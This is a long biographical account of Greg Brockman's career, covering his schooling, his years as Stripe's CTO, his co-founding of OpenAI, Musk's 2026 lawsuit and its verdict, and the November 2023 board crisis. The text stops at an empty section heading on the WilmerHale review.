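# Greg Brockman's career, from Stripe to the presidency of OpenAI

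## Education and five years at Stripe, to 2015

Greg Brockman is an American software engineer who co-founded OpenAI, the company that trains large AI models and makes ChatGPT, and is its president. Before OpenAI, he worked for about five years at Stripe, whose software lets websites and apps accept card payments, and became its first chief technology officer (CTO). Stripe had three people when he arrived and more than two hundred when he left in May 2015. Nearly everything on record about these years comes from Brockman himself, in posts he wrote at the time and interviews he gave a decade later. The posts and interviews mostly agree, but they differ on how much AI had to do with his leaving.

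### North Dakota, Harvard and MIT

Brockman grew up in North Dakota and until ninth grade thought he might become an actor. He turned to mathematics instead, partly because he advanced through it so quickly. His father taught him algebra in sixth grade, and by eighth grade his middle school had no more math courses to offer. In Brockman, swyx and Huang's *#define AI Engineer* (2025), an onstage conference interview, he said he then covered three years of high-school math online in one year. From tenth grade on he took courses at the University of North Dakota.

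Brockman thinks it helped to go to school in a less competitive state. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026) that at a high-powered school in a more competitive state, he would not have stood out and would have had to follow the standard track. He won a silver medal at the 2006 International Chemistry Olympiad, and his website lists a sixth place in the 2007 Intel Science Talent Search, a national contest for high-school research. His entry was about Ducci sequences, which start from a ring of numbers and repeatedly replace each number with its difference from its neighbor.

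He took the following year off and spent much of it on a chemistry textbook, *A Chemical Progression*, meant to teach the subject from mathematical first principles instead of by memorization. He wrote about a hundred pages but never finished the book. A friend who had tried something similar in mathematics told him that no publisher would take a book from someone without a PhD, so he could either pay to publish it himself or make a website. Brockman chose the website and learned to build one from the free tutorials on W3Schools. An early success was a table that re-sorted itself when he clicked on a column. He said in 2025 that he was struck by how everyone can use a program without understanding it, whereas only a few people ever care about a proof.

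In *My path to OpenAI*, a blog post he wrote after leaving Stripe, Brockman had given a different account of how he started programming. In that account, he read Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence during the same year off, and it led him to write a chatbot. The bot could talk convincingly about the weather, but he could find no technique to take it further, so he shelved it. The two accounts are compatible, but the textbook story leaves out how early he became interested in AI.

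Brockman entered Harvard in 2008. By his own account he stayed into his sophomore year, though short biographies often say he left after one year. He told Stratechery that as a freshman he sat in a computer club listening to two seniors argue about obscure technical questions, and assumed he would one day understand them. The seniors graduated, and as a sophomore he was running the club, convinced that he wasn't ready and needed to be around people much better than he was. He was already spending much of his time at MIT, so he transferred. If he remembers correctly, he was still at Harvard in the autumn of 2009, and since he left MIT for Stripe in 2010, he can't have been an MIT student for much more than a year.

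Brockman has no degree from either Harvard or MIT. An MITCNC alumni club page, *Greg Brockman SB '13*, lists him with an MIT bachelor's degree, but when his brother asked, in a question submitted to a 2025 conference, when their parents would give up hoping he'd finish a degree, Brockman answered that they never would.

### What he joined, and as what

Stripe found Brockman through mutual friends. Patrick Collison had gone to MIT and his brother John to Harvard, and people at their startup, then called /dev/payments, were asking around both campuses for good programmers. Brockman's name came up at both. He flew out to meet Patrick in late 2010, arrived at night in a storm, and the two started talking about code. He has said he quit school because these were people he wanted to build something with. In *Leaving Stripe*, his 2015 farewell post, he wrote that he had tried a number of startup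 ideas in college without success and had already concluded that he needed to learn more and find the right collaborators.

Sources disagree about several details of his time there, including where he came in the order of hiring. The page for Cheeky Pint, the podcast that John Collison hosts, calls him Stripe's "first engineer", as does Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, a podcast page from 2026. The biography in InfoQ's *Changing Software Culture to Deliver* (2014) lists him as the second employee. Business Insider's *One of the first employees of $3.5 billion startup Stripe is leaving* is vaguer and safer. Brockman's farewell post nearly settles the question, because it names Patrick, John and Darragh as already working on the company when he met them. With the Collisons as founders and Darragh as the first hire, Brockman was the fourth person and the second employee. He could be the first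 engineer only if Darragh did not count as one, but Brockman's own stories describe a "Dara", presumably the same man, testing payment code through the night.

The headcount is less certain. Some profiles give a rise from 5 to 205 employees. Brockman wrote in the week he left that Stripe had grown from four people in a room to nearly 250 employees on four continents, and he has used 4 and 250 ever since. His figures are better because he recorded them at the time, though 205 may be a correct count from some months earlier.

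Brockman joined Stripe as an engineer in 2010 and became CTO in 2013, though the MIT alumni page makes the common error of listing him as CTO from 2010 to 2015. In *#define CTO*, a long blog post about the job, he wrote that Stripe had "officially declared" him CTO about a year and a half earlier. The post follows several others on his blog about Stellar, a digital-currency network that Stripe helped launch in 2014, so it dates from 2014 at the earliest, and counting back gives 2013. The confusion is understandable because, by his account, colleagues were usually surprised that he didn't already have the title, and he had given a talk on recruiting at a summit for CTOs in 2012.

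### Making card payments simple

He first worked on the parts of Stripe that customers never see, designing the server architecture, building the vault that stores card numbers and writing internal tools for the other engineers. The hard part was working with the card networks, which exchange messages in ISO 8583, a 1980s format that represents a payment as a string of bytes laid out according to fixed rules. Stripe's product was an application programming interface (API), a set of simple commands that a web developer can call to charge a card, while Stripe's own code deals with the banks and the old formats. None of the team had a background in payments. Brockman has said they studied the opaque system until they understood why each piece was there, and only then decided what a developer needed to see of it. He says the same skill helped him later in AI.

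The story Brockman tells most often about this period concerns Wells Fargo. Stripe realized that the payment system it was using would not scale and that it had to move to the bank's. After the deal was done, Stripe was told that the technical integration would take nine months, the usual time. The team treated it like a college problem set. Brockman wrote the code through the night while John Collison tested from the top of the bank's test script and "Dara" worked up from the bottom. In the morning they got on the phone with the person who had to certify the connection, and a test message failed. She was ready to hang up until the following week, as she would with any other customer, but Patrick Collison kept her talking while Brockman edited the code. About five attempts failed. She agreed to come back two hours later, and that time they passed.

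This account relies on Brockman's memory. He told the story at length in 2025 and more briefly in 2026, and he also brought it up with John Collison, who had been in the room and did not dispute it. The details vary a little between versions, with a failure meaning a week's delay in one and a month's in another. Much of the nine months must have been spent waiting, so the story does not describe nine months of programming done in a day. A customer who fails a test, sends the error to its developers and books another call for the next week can spend months on a handful of bugs. Brockman estimated that the one morning saved about six weeks of normal work. He drew the fairly modest lesson that some constraints are real, others are left over from other people's circumstances, and one has to find out which.

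According to a better-known legend of early Stripe, the founders would take a prospective customer's laptop and install the product on the spot. Asked about it in 2025, Brockman agreed, with some hesitation, that this happened only a handful of times. But the team constantly added customers to its chat program, so that those with a broken payment could reach an engineer directly.

### Recruiting, culture and the CTO's job

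From early on, Brockman also did a lot of work outside engineering. He worked out how Stripe would recruit, redesigned its engineering interviews, wrote guides to the company's culture and made its first T-shirts. He also worked on public hacking contests. Soon after the second one opened, he reported 14,000 signups and more than 500 people who had solved every level. A colleague, Nelson Elhage, said that Brockman's job had become full-time "early employee".

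*#define CTO* describes Brockman trying to get out of the CTO job. The summer after he became CTO, he began holding one-to-one meetings with every engineer, all on Tuesdays, which left him so drained that he was barely productive again by the next Tuesday. He saw a choice between a technical path and a people path, and on a friend's advice he looked for a vice president of engineering to take the second. Nobody at Stripe wanted the post, because the company had hired people who liked to build things. The outside candidate, Marc Hedlund, interviewed from ten to six for four days, and all 25 engineers met to discuss hiring him. Once Hedlund started, Brockman handed him the one-to-one meetings and then the recruiting, and slowly realized that he had hired Hedlund for almost exactly the role he himself had grown into.

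To work out what a CTO does, Brockman asked about 20 CTOs and engineering vice presidents. He expected to hear that they were chief architects, the people who decide how the systems fit together, but only one was. The others described themselves as facilitators who connected or mentored senior engineers, and one was in effect head of product. Brockman tried a version of the facilitator role and found that he no longer knew what was going on. All his evidence about the company dated from before Hedlund's arrival and was increasingly out of date. He could think of four ways to stay informed: do the work, talk to lots of people, observe the work, or plan it. He was doing none of them, though he knew which he would enjoy. He had once spent a month reading every code change and thought it mostly wasted, because the effort went into reconstructing what each author had been thinking.

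Brockman returned to code partly to gather information and partly because of his temperament. He succeeded by joining a team and writing code alongside it, after prototypes that he built alone and left for others to maintain had not worked. He admitted to wondering whether he was neglecting more valuable work, but cited another CTO's advice that energy is scarcer than time. In calv.info's *From Founder to CTO*, a friend who had gone from founder to CTO recalled Brockman's account as the first honest view of the role he had seen. Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that he stayed hands-on for almost another decade, a habit he has since given up for management.

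### Leaving Stripe

In May 2015 he published his reasons for leaving Stripe, which were those of a startup founder. He wrote that he had stopped being critical to the company about six months earlier and could have shaped any role he liked, but wanted to create something of his own. He had learned most of what Stripe could teach him about starting a company, but had not decided what to build. He did not mention AI in the post, though near the end he mentioned exploring "some ideas I've been thinking about for as long as I've been programming." He most likely meant AI, since he dated his serious programming to the year he read Turing's paper and built a failed chatbot, but readers in 2015 could not have known that.

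The later accounts put AI at the center. Turing's proposal for building a thinking machine had impressed Brockman more than his famous test, which a machine passes if a person can't tell it from a human in conversation. Turing thought nobody could write down all the rules for such a machine, and suggested making a "child machine" that learns from rewards and punishments. To Brockman this meant that a computer might solve problems its programmer didn't understand. He asked a Harvard professor of language processing about research, but the professor showed him parse trees, diagrams of sentence grammar built on hand-written rules, which were not what Turing had in mind. Then in 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that learned from examples, beat hand-crafted methods developed over decades in an image-recognition contest. In 2013 and 2014 Brockman kept seeing posts on the forum Hacker News about "deep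 learning", the method behind AlexNet. He asked the one person he knew in the field for introductions, which kept leading him to the smartest of his college friends, and he took that as a strong signal about the field.

He also told Stratechery that by 2015 he was thinking a lot about AI safety, and that he ran a weekly reading group at Stripe on AI's long-term future, working through essays and thought experiments found online. This claim has the least support. He made it eleven years later, as president of a company under questioning about its safety record, and neither *#define CTO* nor *Leaving Stripe* mentions the group. But there is no particular reason to doubt him, since a post about management would be unlikely to mention a reading group. A reading list or calendar entry from the time, or one colleague who remembers attending, would be enough to confirm it.

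Brockman's 2026 account of his career choice fits more easily with what he wrote at the time. He said Stripe was going to succeed with or without him, and he could either become a manager, which the next phase required, or start a company. He had earlier hired Hedlund to avoid spending his weeks in one-to-ones. As Brockman was about to leave, Patrick Collison suggested he talk to Sam Altman, who had advised many young people in the same position. Collison had introduced the two a couple of years before, and was half hoping Altman would persuade him to stay. By Brockman's account, Altman saw within three minutes that he had made up his mind and asked what he would do next. Brockman said something in AI, and Altman replied that he was thinking about the same thing. OpenAI eventually grew out of that conversation. After leaving Stripe, Brockman was in New York, unsure how his skills would be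 useful in AI, so he bought some graphics cards, built a machine for training neural networks and set out to try online machine-learning competitions.

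## Founding OpenAI and building its systems, 2015 to 2023

### From a dinner to an apartment

In August 2015, three months after leaving Stripe, Brockman went to a dinner that Altman had organized to talk about a possible AI lab. The other guests included Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher. Brockman later wrote that everyone brought ideas, but that Musk and Altman already had a clear picture of a project to build safe AI for humanity's benefit. Altman drove him home, and later wrote in *Greg*, a blog post about the ideal cofounder, that Brockman asked questions for the first half of the drive, then declared that he was in and planned logistics for the rest. Musk and Altman both had other jobs, so Brockman did most of the organizing.

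Brockman recruited the founding team. Altman said he planned every detail of an interview, researched each candidate's background and kept following up. Brockman also arranged an offsite in Napa, California, for the researchers he wanted, before anyone had an offer or the lab had a legal form. Summify's *OpenAI Co-Founder on the AI Race, the Sam Altman Firing* says he was trying to solve a "symmetry problem", presumably that nobody wanted to commit until the others had. It is a machine-made summary of a 2026 podcast interview with him, so it is a weak source for details.

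On the podcast, Brockman traced OpenAI's technical plan to that offsite. He had earlier recalled writing it down in November 2015, in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI's 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020). The plan had three steps:

1. Solve reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.
2. Solve unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in data that nobody has labeled.
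3. Gradually learn more complicated things.

Brockman has said OpenAI followed this plan for a decade, which is true, but the third step is so vague that almost any AI lab could say the same. The plan also leaves out compute, the chips and data centers that the founders were arguing about within two years.

Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that the nonprofit form was Altman's idea and had made perfect sense as a start. The founders first planned the lab as a research arm of Y Combinator, the startup investor where Altman worked. To raise money, Brockman wrote to Marissa Mayer, then chief executive of Yahoo, naming Musk and several other donors and saying he was giving $100,000 himself. He never gave the money, according to *Greg Brockman is talking about the earliest days of OpenAI* (2026), a reporter's note from the trial described below.

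Brockman and Sutskever signed the public announcement on 11 December 2015. In it, OpenAI (2015) reported $1 billion in commitments, said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years, and listed Brockman among the donors. For a while the lab worked out of his apartment. Altman credits him with doing all the non-technical jobs in that period, including making job offers, defining the culture, ordering supplies and cleaning up after meals.

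### CTO, chairman, president

The 2015 announcement named Brockman CTO and Sutskever research director, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. It named no chief executive, and at some point Altman suggested that Brockman and Sutskever lead the organization together. So at first Brockman's job was much wider than his title, though he saw writing code as the center of it. In *#define CTO OpenAI*, written two years after his post about the CTO job at Stripe, he said he had finally found the role he had been looking for, in which he made other people effective by writing code.

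By December 2020, Tech Brew was describing him as both chairman and CTO. He headed the nonprofit board, which could dismiss the chief executive, but as CTO he also worked under the chief executive, who from 2019 was Altman. He became president in 2022, and Fortune (2023) called him by that title the following May. Although a president usually manages people, Brockman was still programming and, by his own account, continued until about 2023.

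*Empire of AI*, by Karen Hao, reportedly claims that Brockman lost most of his management duties when Altman became chief executive in 2019. The dates make "lost" doubtful, because Brockman had begun retraining in machine learning before Altman took over and would hardly have had time for that while running the lab day to day. In a 2019 post, he wrote that he had dreamed of becoming a machine-learning expert for OpenAI's first three years but had made little progress, then managed the change over the previous nine months. A photograph with the post shows him studying during the 2018 holidays.

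This doesn't refute the claim, because an executive can keep his title while the people who reported to him start reporting to someone else. The new chief executive probably did take some authority from Brockman, who had been co-leading the lab. But Brockman had already handed off his management work at Stripe because he preferred to code, and based on the record, I think he did something similar here. A list of who reported to him at the start and end of 2019 would settle the question.

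### Gym and Dota

Brockman's website lists his OpenAI projects as Gym, OpenAI Five, the company's API and the training of large models such as Codex, which writes computer code. Gym, released in 2016, is a software toolkit for reinforcement learning. It gives researchers a collection of simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to playing Atari games, that all use the same few commands. The learning program picks an action, and Gym returns what the program can now observe and any reward it has earned. The shared commands let researchers run one algorithm on many tasks and compare it with other people's.

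OpenAI Five applied reinforcement learning to Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Players see only part of the map and choose from a large cast of heroes, which can be combined in an enormous number of ways. In his speech at a 2018 match, Brockman said that nobody could program a solution, so the system played 180 years of games against itself every day. Five neural networks controlled the five heroes. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. Before the match, Brockman told the audience that AI systems had beaten good professionals in private, but that nobody had yet seen it happen live.

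OpenAI had started the Dota project to develop reinforcement-learning methods that would scale. According to Summify's account of the podcast, Brockman was surprised by how far a fairly simple algorithm could go with enough compute, using a network about the size of an insect's brain. That raised the question of what a network the size of a human brain could do. The result has limited generality because Dota has a clear winner and a computer can run thousands of games at once, while most useful work offers neither advantage. But it was good evidence that more compute could achieve what cleverer algorithms had not, and OpenAI took the same approach with language models.

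Brockman's part in OpenAI Five is hard to determine. Biographies credit him with leading it, and he introduced the matches in public. By his own account, he was not yet a machine-learning practitioner for most of the project, so whatever he built before late 2018 was probably the software around the learning system.

### From the API to GPT-4

The API gave outside developers access to GPT-3, a language model, in the summer of 2020. Brockman told Tech Brew that this was the first time OpenAI had a general-purpose system that was immediately commercially valuable. OpenAI had built the technology first and then looked for a use. In a podcast that Fortune reported on in 2023, he acknowledged that founders are supposed to do the reverse. By 2020 the lab had given up on publishing everything. He called the decision to hold back GPT-2, an earlier model, the "canonical moment", because developers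 can't take back a powerful system once they have released it.

GPT-4 finished training around August 2022. Brockman told Stratechery that he knew within the first week that it would change the world, because it could give a sensible answer to almost any question. He did not expect much from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November using the older GPT-3.5. The company had been paying about 200 people to test it, which did not suggest strong demand, and the staff could see only the older model's flaws when they compared it with GPT-4. They wanted to launch it mainly to test the servers before GPT-4 arrived.

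ChatGPT's launch was bigger than a quiet "research preview", and every system that could break did. The login system was a major bottleneck. Another was the inference kernels, the low-level programs that run a trained model on graphics chips each time a user sends a message. The production versions were inefficient, so a group of engineers brought over improvements from the faster versions used in research. Brockman said he had written some of those faster versions, "or we had" them on the research side. That hedged remark is the closest he comes to identifying code of his own in the launch.

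On 14 March 2023 he presented GPT-4 in a live video demonstration, in which he photographed a rough sketch of a website from his notebook and had the model turn it into working code. He was the public face of GPT-4, but the demonstration doesn't show how much of the model he built. According to the public record, he wrote code throughout these years and led or publicly represented several projects, but only his own account of the inference kernels connects him to a specific part of a major system. OpenAI's code history would show more of his contributions.

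### Musk's case

In March 2019 OpenAI created its for-profit arm, OpenAI LP. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the new structure would raise more capital for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musk, who had left the board in February 2018, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he testified to having given $38 million. He wanted as much as $134 billion in damages, both men removed from their posts, and OpenAI's later restructuring undone.

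Much of Musk's case against OpenAI came from Brockman's private journal. The public learned of it in January 2026, when Musk's lawyers revealed that they had obtained hundreds of pages. The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* reported that the judge quoted from it in the ruling that sent the case to trial.

The most damaging notes are dated 6 November 2017. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that the two of them truly wanted a "b-corp", their shorthand for a company that pursues a public purpose as well as profit. He didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight, after which Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest with him about wanting a for-profit without him. He wrote that taking the nonprofit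 from Musk and converting it would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers took the notes as evidence that Brockman had planned the conversion, hidden it and known it was wrong.

Newsday (2026) reported that Brockman testified on 4 May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money. OpenAI was then valued at $852 billion, so his stake was about 3.5 percent of the company. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, a report on the same testimony, gives a range from more than $20 billion to perhaps $30 billion. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned him about another journal entry from 2017, which read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Molo asked why he had not given most of the stake to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

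Brockman defended the stake as the product of "blood, sweat, and tears", but he could get it only because OpenAI had created a for-profit arm, since a charity has no shares to give. The size of the stake is weaker evidence of his motives than the $1 billion entry, because nobody in 2017 could have known that OpenAI would be worth hundreds of billions. Brockman wrote the entry for himself while the founders were deciding on a structure.

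### The reply

OpenAI published longer extracts from the notes in January 2026. In a September 2017 call, Musk said they had to work out how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that was also a B-corp or an ordinary corporation. His court filing had quoted only the philanthropic part. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI argued that everyone, including Musk, had agreed that year on a for-profit structure, and that the talks failed because he demanded full control. It said he also wanted majority equity, partly to help pay for an $80 billion city on Mars.

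The line about a lie also reads differently in the longer text. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit, through Shivon Zilis, who handled his dealings with OpenAI. He wanted two more board seats, a promise that they would not quit for some time, and an agreement not to poach staff. OpenAI says Brockman was giving a reason to refuse, since they would have deceived Musk if they accepted and later converted anyway. They never accepted. The next lines of the note support OpenAI's explanation, because in them Brockman works out that they could honestly tell Musk instead that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went.

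*How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Brockman tied the "morally bankrupt" passage to a discussion about removing Musk from the board. Lopatto (2026), reporting from the courtroom, noted his testimony that removal felt right for the mission but wrong personally, so he and Sutskever decided against it. Musk later left of his own accord, convinced that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" relative to Google. OpenAI maintains that he encouraged the others to raise billions their own way. If so, the 2019 conversion was not the one Brockman had called wrong, since Musk had already left.

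The longer text shows that Musk was willing to have a for-profit, but other parts of it are less helpful to OpenAI's defense. OpenAI maintains that the founders' preference for a B-corp was no secret from Musk. However, the same notes include the sentence "the true answer is that we want him out", and nothing in the published extracts shows he knew the others wanted a for-profit without him. OpenAI also chose the extracts and left a gap in the middle of one.

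OpenAI says it created the for-profit arm mainly to pay for compute. Brockman told the podcast that the founders calculated in 2017 that AGI would need more hardware than donations could buy. The notes support this, but show less urgency than the later accounts. Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The founders thought a robot hand and five-on-five Dota might transform their fundraising. But they also told Musk they would eventually need $10 billion, and he thought nobody would give a nonprofit that much. By January 2018, Musk had briefly agreed to raise the same sum by selling a digital currency through a for-profit subsidiary.

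I find the compute argument for OpenAI taking on investors convincing, mainly because Musk, who later had every reason to deny it, accepted it at the time. It doesn't explain why Brockman needed a stake this large, or rule out that he also wanted to be rich. The journal suggests he had both motives.

### The verdict

Two days before the trial began, Musk texted Brockman to see whether he was interested in settling. When Brockman proposed that both sides drop their claims, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the exchange from the jury.

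After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as too late under a three-year limit (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

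That ended the case in the trial court without deciding why Brockman and the others had created the for-profit arm. A time limit depends on when a plaintiff knew, or should have known, enough to sue, so Musk could have missed it whether the founders honestly needed money for compute or set out to enrich themselves. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the timing questions on the verdict form, so OpenAI won without a finding that it had acted properly.

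Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder's headline describes him as already appealing, but its text reports only an announcement, as does the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Even a successful appeal might only reopen the question of timing. A court would have to hear the claims themselves to learn more about motive, ideally with evidence that included the whole 2017 journal and the records of how OpenAI decided who got equity in 2019 and how much.

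## The 2023 removal, the return and the 2024 leave

### Five days in November

In early November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three of them, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at the company. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University center that studies security and technology. The bylaws let a majority remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. On Friday, 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman, the chairman, from the board.

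Altman learned of his firing on a video call at about noon. According to Brockman's account, which Fortune (2023) reported the next day, Sutskever had asked Altman to join. Within half an hour Sutskever had invited Brockman to a second call. According to Summify's machine-generated podcast summary, Brockman heard no substantial reasons.

OpenAI (2023) announced that Brockman was "stepping down as chairman of the board" and would "remain in his role at the company, reporting to the CEO." Mira Murati, who had been CTO until that day, was now interim CEO. The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no reason for removing Brockman. They did not mention that he had also lost his board seat, though their list of remaining directors omitted him.

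Brockman quit a few hours later. In a message quoted by Fortune (2023), he told staff he was proud of what they had built and still believed in the mission, but wrote, "based on today's news, I quit." Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, resigned too.

On Saturday morning the group met at Altman's house and designed a backup company called "Phoenix", according to the notes for The Knowledge Project's *OpenAI Co-Founder* (2026), a podcast episode in which Brockman told the story. Altman has separately confirmed the general idea. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman's first reaction was to start another AI company, which he planned to pitch to investors with Brockman. Airbnb head Brian Chesky and investor Ron Conway helped talk him out of it. Chesky thought Altman should fight harder for OpenAI first.

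On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The board had led Altman to expect his job back, but instead it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.

Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest backer. On Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company to lead a new AI research team. Brockman testified at the 2026 trial, Lopatto reported, that Nadella had called to ask whether something terrible had happened, and that he told Nadella no. After that, Brockman also had the option of running a startup inside Microsoft, but he never took it up.

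The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought the two men back. Sutskever signed it and apologized in a public post for his part in the firing. Brockman treats that post as the turning point. Sutskever testified at trial that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

The letter shows that nearly all staff wanted the company to survive. They also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned share sale at a valuation of $86 billion. The letter is poor evidence of what they thought of Brockman as a colleague. Sutskever, for example, signed it after sending the directors a memo criticizing Brockman.

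The board agreed on Tuesday, 21 November, to rehire both men, and by Wednesday they were back.

### President, but no longer a director

Brockman returned as president but not as chairman or a director. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman of a board that also included the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Altman also returned without a seat but, unlike Brockman, regained his in March 2024, when the board also added three new members.

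Brockman's presidency had never come with a clearly defined area of authority. When OpenAI (2022) created the role, it said the position reflected his "personal coding contributions on our critical path together with company strategy", and that he was then working on training its main AI systems. Altman acknowledged the problem in a message to staff, which Fortune (2023) dates to 29 November. In the version that Altman and Taylor published, he wrote that he and Brockman were "partners in running this company" and had "never quite figured out how to communicate that on the org chart". He meant this as a compliment, but the arrangement was difficult for anyone whose job overlapped with Brockman's. Murati, who returned as CTO, had reportedly complained to the board about it.

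### The complaints about him

The best-documented complaint is a memo by Sutskever. In a sworn deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said the outside directors had asked him for screenshots to support his concerns about Altman. He wrote them a 52-page memo, sent by disappearing email, that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought they should fire Altman. He also confirmed that he had written a similar memo critical of Brockman and sent it to the board.

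Musk's lawyers had to go to court to get the second memo, and a magistrate judge ordered Sutskever to hand it over in October 2025. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) summarized the ruling but mistakenly named Brockman as the memo's author. According to CTech, the magistrate later set a deadline of 5 November unless Sutskever obtained a stay. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025) reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order on 31 October and wrote that the board had "reviewed" the memo before firing Altman. There is also sworn testimony that the memo existed and reached the directors.

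The memo's contents are much less certain. In her 2025 book *The Optimist*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey reportedly describes a document about alleged bullying by Brockman that Sutskever gave the board. This is presumably the same memo, but her account appears to rest on unnamed sources. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to her for her Journal article on the firing and did not know who had.

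A lawyer asked him about two of the article's claims. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman, but said he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, rather than to cheer. His answers suggest that Hagey is reliable on the main facts but overstates the details a little, though neither claim was about Brockman.

Hagey also reported Murati's complaint. According to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of Hagey's reporting, Murati told the board that Brockman went around her to Altman. She reportedly also said that Brockman and Altman's relationship made it impossible for her to do her job. As CTO, Murati was responsible for technical decisions that Brockman could try to get changed by talking to his co-founder.

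Murati has since testified under oath, but the testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) is about Altman. She said he told different people opposite things. Her complaint about Brockman therefore still depends on Hagey's sources, although Altman's remark about the org chart makes it easy to believe.

Hagey and her Journal colleague Deepa Seetharaman have both reported that other employees asked Altman many times to rein Brockman in, again apparently relying on unnamed people. As colleagues, the two reporters may have shared sources, so their accounts aren't two independent confirmations.

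In his memo about Altman, Sutskever also wrote that Brockman had been "essentially fired from Stripe". He testified that Murati had told him this and that it had not occurred to him to check with Brockman. The claim fits badly with Brockman's account of leaving, in which Patrick Collison half hoped to keep him.

The other claim concerns Dario Amodei's time at OpenAI, before he co-founded its rival Anthropic. Sutskever wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the demand. He testified that he did not know the exact terms but thought they were unfair, and that Altman should have refused. Sutskever also said that the directors discussed a merger on the weekend after the firing, in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The talks were very brief, but a merger could have put Amodei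 in charge of OpenAI, which Brockman had just left.

The strongest case against Brockman is that three of OpenAI's most senior people objected to working with him, while more junior staff were complaining to Altman. Sutskever's complaints are especially hard to dismiss because he had no obvious reason to invent them about a close friend. Brockman said the two had been "joined at the hip", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, a copy of a news report from the trial.

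But the objections are less independent than they look. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo on Altman came from Murati, including one of texts between Brockman and Altman. Sutskever did not interview the other people he named as witnesses, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." His memo on Brockman may have been better founded, because he had worked with Brockman for eight years and would have seen much of his behavior firsthand.

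The complaints may not be why Brockman lost his board seat, even if every one was accurate. The directors planned to keep him as president, which would be odd if they thought he was bullying staff badly enough to justify dismissal. They may simply have wanted Altman's closest ally off the board. Toner's explanation at the trial, a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to oversight, was about Altman. The memo and the directors' messages from that week would show how much Brockman's conduct mattered.

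### Brockman's explanation

Brockman has attributed the crisis to personal tensions that OpenAI's leaders did not address in time. He told Stratechery in September 2026 that "we" had failed to have the hard conversations, and that the details had little to do with anything technologically interesting. Asked whether ChatGPT's unexpected success was to blame, he said he saw no "direct causal link", though everyone felt the stakes more heavily as the technology advanced. He also said that a couple of years earlier the company had accumulated "a lot of management debt", which it had since worked off.

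Brockman's account is compatible with most of the complaints. Murati's is about an unresolved interpersonal tension, and Brockman did not deny it or say which conversations he should have had himself. His account fits the complaints about Altman less well. Toner and Sutskever both described a problem with his honesty, and if a board can't trust what its chief executive says, the problem is more than a personality clash.

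He is probably right that ChatGPT did not directly cause the firing. Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year before November 2023, so his doubts began around ChatGPT's launch or earlier. The product's success could still have worsened the conflict by giving the same executives more to fight over.

### The WilmerHale review

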